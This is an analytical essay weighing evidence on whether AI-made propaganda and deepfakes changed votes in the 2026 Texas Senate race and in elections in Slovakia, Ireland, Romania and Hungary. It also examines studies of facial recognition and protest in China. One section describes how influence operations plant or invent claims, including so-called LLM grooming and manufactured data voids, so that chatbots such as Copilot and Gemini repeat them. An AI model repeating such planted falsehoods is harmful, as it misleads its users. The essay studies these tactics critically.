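4. One video reached about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company.
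5. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The other two large accounts had deleted their posts.

Meduza gives a later figure of more than 1.3 million views for one post. These counts include repeat views, viewers outside Texas and possibly bots. The video's spread through several groups of followers on X would put it in at least Category 2.

Storm-1516 had already made similar false accusations in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. A week after the Talarico videos, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reported on further videos in the campaign that misused the names and photographs of real people to malign two Democratic Senate candidates.

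Democrat James Talarico won the 2026 Texas Senate election with 55% of the vote to Republican Ken Paxton's 43%, according to KVIA's *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026). Talarico received almost 4.4 million early votes, more than Paxton's total of about 4.25 million. CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) describes the result as a major gain that the party had long sought.

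These figures imply a Talarico lead of roughly 1.2 million votes. To reverse it, about 600,000 of his voters would have had to switch to Paxton. Even if every view on the first day had come from a different Talarico voter, 70% of those viewers would have had to switch.

The result doesn't show that the video had no effect. Suppose 200,000 Texas voters saw it and 3% of them switched to Paxton. Talarico's lead would have shrunk by 12,000 votes, or about 0.1 percentage points, which no opinion poll could detect. No published estimate of the actual effect appears to exist. Graham and Svolik compared votes cast before and after a candidate in Montana assaulted a journalist, but their method would not work well here because only one day of early voting came before the video.

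The aim may not have been to persuade people to switch candidates. Linvill told NPR that it is very hard to persuade anyone of anything, but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, thinks late posts like these are meant to stir up anger or fear and so affect turnout. If she is right, a survey of candidate preference alone could miss the posts' effect.

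Official assessments mostly don't address whether propaganda changed votes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said before the election that nothing suggested foreign states could interfere with the mechanics of voting. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, reports that the agencies found no successful foreign interference in the 2024 presidential election, although Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. The assessment is classified. If the agencies use "interference" as Himes does, their finding covers voting systems but not the effect of propaganda on votes.

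### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

The Talarico claim soon spread beyond X. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked chatbots about accusations of sexual abuse against Talarico. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that people can therefore use AI to distribute propaganda as well as make it.

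A chatbot could be more influential than a social media feed because its users have asked a question and are already paying attention, and because they see an answer from a familiar company rather than a post from a stranger. Propagandists have long looked for trusted channels. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Russia placed articles on independent news sites in 2016, recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and secretly funded American influencers in 2024.

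There is no measure of reach, because NewsGuard's staff asked the questions and nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many voters asked the same thing that day. The Breakout Scale helps little, since it dates from before chatbots were in wide use. The case arguably fits Category 4, because an established source outside social media repeated the claim, but a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked, unlike a newspaper story, which reaches all the paper's readers.

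Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported an earlier NewsGuard test of ten chatbots, which used 57 prompts about stories from fake local news sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the false stories 32% of the time. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian propaganda, and Lawfare reports that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Because NewsGuard chose the questions to test known falsehoods, these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

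Some people think Russia is planting claims online for chatbots to find, a tactic they call LLM grooming. The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Quelle and colleagues, far more than any human audience would read. If the tactic works, chatbots should absorb Russian claims from these articles and repeat them, even on subjects that reliable outlets have covered well.

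The other explanation is thin reporting. When a claim is new or obscure, reliable information about it may not exist yet, a gap researchers call a data void. A chatbot that searches the web then finds only the propaganda. If this is right, chatbots should go wrong mainly on new or obscure claims and improve once journalists publish a correction.

The evidence suggests that chatbots repeat propaganda mainly because reliable reporting on some topics is scarce. In an audit published in October 2025 by the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly where better sources were scarce. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026)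 reports that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse. One question, described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

The Talarico case fits this explanation too. The claim was less than a day old, too recent for the models to have learned it in training, so it almost certainly came from a web search. The Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or only benefited from them.

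Thin reporting doesn't rule out intent, however. An operator can create a data void by inventing an event, because honest journalists will have had no reason to cover it. Lawfare gives the example of a story about a Danish fighter pilot who never existed. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* describes a Russian operation that invented a Human Rights Watch report that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross a river into Hungary. Eleven Pravda sites repeated the story. An AI company can defend against such stories without knowing the operator's intentions, for instance by having its chatbot warn users when it finds few sources or only unreliable ones.

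### How far to trust the record

Most of the people who report influence operations have an interest in how those operations are perceived. AI companies benefit from appearing vigilant and from finding that the operations they caught had little effect. Threat intelligence firms sell protection against the danger they describe. Himes belongs to the party that the Russian videos mostly attacked. Contractors such as GoLaxy have a reason to exaggerate their abilities to clients. These interests do not make the reports false, and several independent groups attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516. But they are a reason to trust a dated post or a leaked instruction more than anyone's estimate of its importance.

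Detected operations are also a biased sample, which is a more basic problem. Suppose 100 operations are under way, 90 of them clumsy and 10 skilful, and investigators catch 60% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They will find 54 clumsy operations and one skilful one, so skilful operations will make up about 2% of the published record, although they are 10% of the total. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, reasonably describes threat reports as offering only "a glimpse" of changing tactics.

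In the United States, investigators may also be catching a smaller share of operations than they used to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has scaled back work against foreign disinformation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. A fall in reported operations could therefore mean that there were fewer operations or that fewer people were looking for them.

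Those who worry about AI can fairly argue that the record shows little effect because the successful operations have escaped notice. This is less plausible for public videos, because a video needs a large audience to affect a national election, and a large audience includes people who will investigate it. Researchers identified the Talarico videos within days. An operation that works through private messages, small groups or individual conversations could stay hidden much longer. But if nobody could ever check the argument, it would be compatible with any evidence.

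Criminal investigations can uncover influence operations that platforms miss. A US indictment in 2024 revealed that employees of RT had secretly funded a company that published American influencers. That operation reached large audiences through popular human presenters, so the most successful hidden operations may not be the ones that rely most on AI.

Investigators could also estimate how many operations they are missing by comparing independent lists. If one team finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, they have found 50 between them. The second team found half of the first team's operations, which suggests that it finds about half of all operations. Its 30 would then be half of a total of about 60, leaving about ten undetected. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all operations are equally easy to find. Since some are much better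 hidden than others, the true total is probably higher.

Neither method shows whether a hidden operation changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would need to repeat what Eady and colleagues did in 2016, with a panel of voters who agree to share their social media feeds and chatbot conversations. When an operation came to light months later, researchers could check which voters had encountered it and whether their views had changed more than those of similar people who had not.

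## Elections in which AI-made content was prominent

Parties and candidates post much of the AI-made content in election campaigns under their own names, so researchers can count it and compare it with the polls and the result. It is harder to tell whether the content changed enough votes to matter, even in the elections where it caused the most alarm.

### How common the content is

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections around the world, collected by *WIRED*. For each case, they worked out what people had used AI for and what similar content would have cost without it. They found that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, conclusions Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. Like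 Simon and Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think it more useful to ask why people want misinformation than how much of it AI can supply.

One notorious American deepfake of 2024 was a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician said he made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. According to Schneier, AI did not drive two of the major falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about pet-eating and hurricane relief.

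Journalists notice striking cases, so a list like *WIRED*'s can't show how much AI content ordinary campaigns produce. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) tried to measure this in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They listed 12,977 candidates for American federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, collected text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails they could find, and ran the material through AI detectors. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images.

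The 6.1% figure for campaign images could be mostly error. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 images, half of them AI-made. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 genuine images (5.2% of all 340), or roughly one in ten. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of campaign images even if none were AI-made. It also missed about a third of the AI-made images, so the true share could be higher or lower. The trend is more informative, because a constant error rate would not produce one. AI scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures, but not between 2023 and 2024.

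Candidates almost never disclosed using AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no disclosure in any of them. They also found that incumbents' AI scores were about 20% lower than challengers'. Easily produced persuasion is most dangerous to democracy when it favors the people already in power, but in American campaigns AI use leans slightly toward challengers. American incumbents, however, lack the control over national media that Hungary's government had.

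### Four elections side by side

Four European elections are more useful than the averages because AI-made content became a public issue in each. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. The fourth, Romania's, is the only one a court annulled.

| Election | AI-made content | Who made it | Known audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, September 2023 | Fake audio of a party leader planning to rig the vote | Nobody named | Thousands of shares | The target's party lost by 4.9 points |
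| Romania, November 2024 | An unknown part of a large social media campaign | Companies with Russian links, according to prosecutors | About 100 million views for one TikTok hashtag | The campaign's favorite came first, and the court annulled the vote |
| Ireland, October 2025 | Fake video of a candidate withdrawing | Nobody named | Wide, but no count | The target won with 63.36% |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Many videos attacking the opposition | Mainly the governing party and its allies | Up to 28 million plays for one video | The governing party lost, 36.3% to 55.8% |

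The outcomes of the four elections did not correspond to the size of the audience for AI-made content. The party with by far the best-documented reach lost heavily, and the one apparent success came from a single clip with a few thousand recorded shares. This alone doesn't show that AI-made content is harmless, since the elections differed in almost every other way.

### Late fakes in Slovakia and Ireland

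Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip spread on Facebook and TikTok. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. Slovakia's 48-hour pre-election moratorium made it hard for the party and the media to respond. More than a year later, police were preparing to investigate the clip for a third time.

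In the last week before the vote, one polling company had Robert Fico's party, Smer, 1.5 points ahead of Progressive Slovakia, and another had it 0.5 points ahead. Smer won by 22.9% to 18%. Demény and colleagues conclude that the clip's impact was visible in the results. The evidence supports only the weaker claim in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, a shorter article by the same team (Krekó, Demény and colleagues), that audio deepfakes "might have had an impact" in Slovakia.

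Smer was already ahead in both polls, so there is no sign that the clip changed which party came first. At most, it widened Smer's lead from an average of one point in the polls to 4.9 points in the election. In a poll of 1,000 people, chance can shift the gap between two parties of this size by about four points either way, and averaging two such polls reduces that to just under three. Sampling error alone therefore does not quite explain the 3.9-point increase, but polls also have errors that a larger sample would not fix, because some voters refuse to answer and others decide on the last day. In Romania a year later, exit polls gave 16% to a candidate who won almost 23%. Late changes of mind cannot explain that error, because the pollsters were questioning people who had just voted.

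The size of the required effect is another reason for doubt. About three million Slovaks voted, so for the clip to have widened the gap by four points, some 60,000 of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If 3 in every 100 listeners switched, two million people would have had to hear the clip before voting. Only about a fifth of voters supported Progressive Slovakia, so at that rate about one in seven of its supporters who heard the clip would have had to change sides. A smaller effect, perhaps a few tenths of a point, is entirely possible, but no poll could confirm it or rule it out.

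Slovakia is also the only one of the four countries where the apparent beneficiary of a fake came to power. But Smer won less than a quarter of the vote and needed partners to govern. Anyone who blames the clip for what the government did later has to show that a slightly narrower win would have led to a different coalition.

The Irish case shows that comparing polls from before and after a fake can mislead. During the 2025 presidential campaign, someone made a TikTok video in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to say she loved "money, the banks, and Hamas". Three days before the vote, a more serious fake showed Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed it, but it had already confused many of her supporters. Demény and colleagues report that her support peaked at 44% in a poll on 21 October and stood at 40% on 23 October, the day before the election. But she won with 63.36%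 of first-preference votes.

The four-point drop may not be an effect of the video. The *Irish Examiner* reported the 40% poll under a headline saying that Connolly had extended her lead over her rival, Humphreys, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in her support. This suggests that the two polls used different methods or had different numbers of undecided voters. Even with identical methods, two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four points by chance. Interviewers for the later poll may also have reached some people before they had seen the video.

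The same method would credit the fake video with the 23-point rise in Connolly's share between the last poll and the count, which is absurd. Much of that rise is probably because the poll included undecided voters and the count of valid votes did not. Comparing shares across time in this way attributes every change in the interval to one event, including changes in what the numbers measure. The video may well have cost Connolly some votes, but not enough to change the result, since Connolly won with 63%.

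### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom hardly any pollster expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 2,120,401 votes, or 22.94%. Elena Lasconi came second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. On 2 December, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the result. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's campaign. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round, the court annulled the election.

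*Undermining democracy*, a report from the European Digital Media Observatory, summarises the documents' allegations. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. The campaign had a budget of about €1 million, including $381,000 in TikTok payments, but Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing. Under one hashtag, influencers described a candidate like Georgescu without naming him or marking the videos as political advertising.

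The hashtag with Georgescu's name had about 100 million views, but these include views of videos that attacked him, and the count peaked around 27 November, three days after the first round. TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR with mass comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates that activity to December 2024, so it can't have affected the first round.

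It is unclear how much of the campaign involved AI. Reuters' *Romanian parliament sees evidence of election meddling, committee says* quotes Mihai Weber, the head of a parliamentary committee, as saying that attackers had used AI to influence the public agenda. In September 2025 the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, spoke of an "inflation" of AI-made messages and identified four companies with links to Russia, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). His office's report lists AI-generated content alongside more than 2,000 Facebook pages, cloned news sites and advertisements made to look like articles. Neither official gave a figure for the AI-made share. Researchers working for EDMO left audio and video out of their detailed analysis, so they could not have measured this share.

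The answer also depends on what counts as AI. TikTok uses a machine-learning system to recommend videos, and the campaign's organisers seem to have exploited it, so in that sense AI was central. If misuse means AI-generated content, AI was one tool among several, and people with 25,000 accounts and a budget for influencers could have run most of this campaign without it.

Georgescu's voters also had their own reasons to support him. The Green European Journal cites political scientists who point to inequality and long-standing anger at the main parties. Lasconi, who also ran against the political establishment, came second without being accused of benefiting from the operation. Another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, had been barred from running, which probably sent some of her voters to Georgescu. He would have missed the second round if he had lost about 350,000 votes, a sixth of his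 total, or somewhat fewer if they had gone to Lasconi and Ciolacu. A campaign on this scale may have won him that many votes, but nobody has shown that it did.

The annulment is easiest to defend as a response to broken rules. A candidate who reports no spending while others pay for a large hidden campaign has an unlawful advantage, even if no one can measure how many votes it won. Second and third place were separated by 2,740 votes, so even a small distortion could have changed who reached the second round. Waiting was also risky, because the second round was two days away and might have put the beneficiary in office before investigators had finished. Prosecutors have since published material that strengthens the evidence that a Russian-linked operation took place.

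Critics who say the annulment harmed democracy point to gaps in the judges' reasoning. In March 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul an election only as a last resort and only if irregularities demonstrably affected the outcome. The Romanian judges did not try to show that irregularities had affected the outcome, and they did not explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Romania, suggests they could have disqualified Georgescu and let the second round go ahead, though the legality of that is debatable. The intelligence documents alleged Russian meddling but contained little concrete evidence of direct Russian involvement, Reuters reported at the time. In a poll shortly after the annulment, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision.

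Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, has since narrowed the official case for annulling the first vote. On 27 November 2026, he said the grounds were opaque campaign funding and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Later that day he clarified that, in strictly legal terms, it did not matter whether a state was behind the opaque use of digital technology, but that Russia had nonetheless tried to manipulate the vote (Cistelican, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor*).

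Dan had promised voters a detailed report on the annulment. He first suggested it would come out by the end of January 2026, and his staff later moved the date to the end of April. In September he was still explaining why he had not published it (Ionescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*). On 23 November AUR presented its own report and told journalists that the president's "does not exist" (Ionescu, 2026, *AUR prezintă un raport cu „trei lucruri extrem de grave”*). At the end of November there was still no sign of Dan's report. Prosecutors have had a criminal case open over the annulment since July, following 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*).

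The annulment meets the "state-led" condition for democratic backsliding better than any deepfake does, because a state institution interfered directly with an election. It is less clear that it did lasting damage. Romanians chose a president five months later, and AUR, which calls the annulment a coup, remained free to campaign on it and reached about 38% in one survey of voting intentions. Trust in the presidency fell from nearly 35% to around 28% between July 2025 and January 2026, but austerity and tax rises are an obvious alternative explanation. The greater danger is the precedent. If courts can cancel a result without showing that manipulation changed it, a less scrupulous government could use the fear of AI to get rid of a result it dislikes.

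### Hungary's AI campaign

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 is a much better test of AI in the hands of an incumbent. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years when it faced Péter Magyar's TISZA party, and Guriev and Treisman use Orbán's Hungary as an example of informational autocracy. Much of the evidence comes from Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute whose staff wrote *Synthetic Influence* and a later study of Fidesz's defeat. They are openly critical of Orbán's government, so their counts of views and advertisements, which others can check, deserve more confidence than their judgements about what the AI-made videos achieved.

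The main themes were war and foreign control. One realistic 33-second video from Fidesz showed a girl waiting for her father to return from the front, where his captors execute him. Another showed Magyar taking orders by phone from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A third showed Ukraine's president watching users of TISZA's mobile app in real time. NEM, a Fidesz-aligned group, published a video of Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering to himself. Orbán's campaign chief posted a deepfake of Magyar talking about pension cuts, using the words of other people linked to his party. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

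The opposition also used AI, on a smaller scale. Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the small Democratic Coalition party, posted six realistic AI-generated videos of Hungarians abroad laughing as they said they would vote for Orbán. Each had between 141,000 and 330,000 views. Demény and colleagues do not identify TISZA as a heavy user of AI.

Few of the pro-government videos were meant to pass as real footage. In *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Fülöp and Teczár (2026), of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, describe them as easily recognisable as AI and meant to stir emotion. Fülöp and Teczár were also surprised by how little foreign operators added. Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Talarico videos in the 2026 US midterms, produced fake news articles about TISZA politicians that reached 100,000 users at most.

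NEM's most popular video, a cartoon, had 28 million plays in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. Play counts greatly overstate the number of viewers. A Christmas video in which a "TISZA Santa Claus" brings a family harmful presents had 17 million plays, while Meta's advertising records show that it reached at least 1.9 million people, an average of up to nine plays per person. That audience still equals nearly a quarter of the electorate, far more than the 2% reach that seemed ambitious for a campaign chatbot.

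### What the Hungarian survey measured

In late March 2026, the polling company Medián surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital. Seventy-three percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Among those who had seen such videos, 52% had at some point been unsure whether one was real. Thirty-seven percent had believed a video and only later learned that it was fake or altered.

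All of these figures depend on what people noticed. Someone who watched a deepfake and never realized it was fake would not count as deceived, and might not count as having seen one. Demény and colleagues describe the 37% in one place as a share of all respondents and in another as a share of those who had seen such videos. On the second reading, it would be about 27% of adults. The question was whether people had ever believed a fake, not whether it changed their opinion of a party.

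In the survey, 88% of TISZA supporters reported seeing AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether the videos drove people to the opposition or the gap has other causes. Younger and better-educated people also reported seeing more of the videos, and people who already distrust the government may be quicker to call its videos fake. Some Fidesz supporters may have seen the same videos and taken them for real, or not thought of them as AI.

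Respondents agreed most about acceptability, with nine in ten considering AI-made or AI-altered video entirely unacceptable in politics and 3% considering it at least somewhat acceptable.

### Rival explanations for the defeat

Fidesz lost by 19.5 points. Political Capital argues that the AI campaign failed because people had heard the warnings of war so often that more vivid versions won nobody over. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Among government supporters, 78% believed the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider population rejected it.

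Saturation could explain these figures, but so could a message that never appealed to anyone outside the party's base. The public's disapproval of AI videos is weaker evidence than Political Capital suggests. If 90% of adults reject such videos and 36.3% of voters chose Fidesz, most Fidesz voters must have disapproved of the videos and voted for the party anyway. Similarly, Americans in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment disapproved of their own party's deceptive use of AI but liked the party no less.

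A change in advertising rules also hurt Fidesz. In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on political advertisements on Meta and Google, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. Both companies then stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union. Fülöp and Teczár recall that in earlier campaigns people could not watch a YouTube video without seeing a pro-government advertisement. This was no longer true in 2026. Magyar's posts also drew more reactions than Orbán's, although Fidesz posted more.

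The advertising ban helps explain why Fidesz lost its dominance online, but not why the AI videos failed to save it. Most of the biggest videos came out after the ban, and NEM bought advertisements for them anyway. Meta's filters often failed to recognise the advertisements as political, or did so only after the campaign. The ban also makes the videos' effect harder to estimate, because Fidesz turned to AI video just as it lost most of its ordinary advertising. A fall in its support after October 2025 could therefore reflect a loss of advertising that the videos only partly made up for.

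The timing best supports another explanation, that Hungarians finally had a credible alternative. TISZA won 30% of the vote in the 2024 European elections, three months after it was formed. By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected TISZA to win than Fidesz. The shift toward TISZA began before the largest AI videos, which appeared from October onwards and did not reverse it.

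Living standards, corruption and failing public services probably mattered at least as much. Political Capital stresses that its study covers communication and does not treat the economy as secondary. It argues that propaganda stopped working partly because it could no longer override voters' daily experience. This makes it hard to separate the economy's share of the defeat from the challenger's, since discontented voters were receptive to Magyar and he offered them an alternative. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials then damaged Orbán's claim to be defending the country's sovereignty.

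### Votes the videos may still have won

The videos may still have affected the result, but measuring their effect would require knowing how Fidesz would have done without them. Fidesz lost to TISZA by 36.3% to 55.8%. If it would otherwise have lost by 34.3% to 57.8%, the videos narrowed its defeat by four percentage points. They widened it by the same amount if Fidesz would otherwise have lost by 38.3% to 53.8%, which would mean they put off more voters than they persuaded. Political Capital thinks the videos reinforced existing loyalties and may also have made some Fidesz voters sceptical, which would push the result in opposite directions.

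The videos may also have increased turnout among loyal Fidesz supporters, the group with whom the party's war message was strongest. An opinion survey would not detect any resulting increase in turnout.

Even a small effect could have mattered for Hungary's institutions. TISZA won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than the 133 it needed to change the constitution on its own. A shift of a few points could not have kept Orbán in office, but it might have decided whether the new government had that power. The old government's weakening of courts and media was a different matter. It dates from well before generative AI, so the videos of 2025 and 2026 could at most have helped to preserve it. (Its law on facial recognition works through fear of identification, and an election result is no test of that.)

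In this campaign, two anonymous Facebook pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran a total of 473 advertisements with AI-made war videos, all aimed at a single constituency near Budapest where the justice minister was standing. Four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a district of about 76,000 voters. Fülöp and Teczár consider it impossible to prove whether disinformation decided an election. That is right if the only evidence is the national result, but a researcher could also compare the change in the Fidesz vote in this constituency with the change in similar districts that did not receive the advertisements. A minister's seat may also have attracted extra canvassers and money, so the comparison would have to account for them.

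## Statistical studies of AI surveillance and protest

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China, where hundreds of local governments bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts. Researchers can therefore compare places under the same national government. But China was not a democracy, so applying the findings to democracies requires further argument.

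### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. Its data on unrest come from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. The data cover 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands for things such as material aid or threats of actions such as a boycott.

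To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues then compared prefectures (regions one level below a province) quarter by quarter, adjusting for lasting differences between them and for nationwide trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (18 events), police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations (about 0.7 contracts) in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, and the increase faded over the following quarters, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

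This pattern could still be a coincidence. If a city grows quickly, for example, land disputes may cause protests while higher tax revenue pays for new police equipment.

### Good protest weather

Researchers can use weather to get around this problem. Two prefectures may have the same grievances on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China. If a thunderstorm hits one of them, people gather only in the other. Local politics has no influence on where the storm falls, so which prefecture has unrest is close to random. If the dry prefecture then buys more facial recognition, the unrest is the likely reason.

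The estimated effect is the difference in contracts divided by the difference in events. For example, if prefectures with good protest weather have five more events than the others and then buy 0.2 more contracts, the effect is 0.2 divided by five, or 0.04 contracts per event.

Because it is hard to know in advance which weather favors protest, Beraja and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the combinations of 18 measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, that best predicted unrest. One of the strongest predictors was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in the country. With this method, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased police purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the original estimate of 0.20. However, the algorithm divides the data at random, and when they repeated the analysis with 100 random divisions, the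 median estimate was 0.24. The true effect may therefore be close to the original estimate.

The reasoning fails if weather affects police purchases by any route other than unrest. A storm might ruin a harvest and leave less money for equipment, or it might damage cameras that the police then replace. Beraja and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for local economic output and government revenue, which makes the effect on budgets less worrying but does not address damaged cameras.

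Another weakness is that the method also relies on unrest elsewhere, which is not random. Weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest, and it did not predict police purchases at all. If the stormiest prefectures also happened to modernise their police fastest in years of high national unrest, that modernisation could look like a response to local unrest. Adjusting for population, output and revenue reduces this risk but can't remove it.

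### How far unrest fell

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether good protest weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. Without its control terms, their model is:

Unrest = a × AI + b × W + c × (AI × W)

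Here AI is the number of facial-recognition contracts the police had signed by the previous quarter, and W is how much the weather favors unrest, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimates are b = 0.92 and c = −0.23. If the weather becomes one standard deviation more favorable to unrest, unrest therefore rises by 0.92 standard deviations where the police have an average amount of AI, and by 0.69, or 25% less, where they have one standard deviation more. These rises equal about 17 and 13 events per quarter. Both are far above the average of 2.4 events per prefecture because a few places with a great deal of unrest make the standard deviation large.

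The estimate concerns how strongly unrest responds to the weather, which is narrower than the suppression of unrest described in the paper's abstract. Because W averages zero, the last term cancels out when averaged over all weather, which leaves a. The estimate of a is −0.008, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter (6% of the average), and it is indistinguishable from zero with all controls included. It is also an unreliable estimate of the total effect, because police buy more AI in restless places, which could hide a real reduction. The study is good evidence that police AI dampens unrest when the weather favors it, but we don't know how much unrest it prevents overall.

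Surveillance cameras alone made no detectable difference. Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests by more than half.

Beraja and colleagues also checked other explanations. If prefectures that buy a lot of AI were simply better governed, AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should have had the same dampening effect, but it had no detectable one. Prefectures with more past unrest also did not respond differently to the weather. Still, police AI is not randomly distributed as the weather is, and a police force that buys facial recognition may also pay more informants. The result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for police hiring, but informants don't appear in hiring records.

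According to Cheung (2024), Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that such human sources matter more to political control in China than facial recognition does. Beraja and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability. But they found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small piece of evidence for the theory that automation reduces a ruler's dependence on staff, though it doesn't show that AI replaced anyone who might have refused an order.

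The results fit the threshold model, in which police prevent a protest by finding the few people who would start it. But the study doesn't measure private opinion, so it can't show whether discontent stayed the same while protest became riskier.

### More arrests and less welfare

If surveillance works by identifying organisers, it should lead to more arrests of activists. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese surveillance programme that began before facial recognition was widespread. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in places such as hotels and railway stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, and police later added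 facial recognition.

Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not. Suppose political arrests rise from two to five in counties with the system and from two to three in the others. One of the three additional arrests would probably have happened anyway, and the method attributes the other two to surveillance. This attribution is valid only if arrests would have followed the same trend in both groups without the system.

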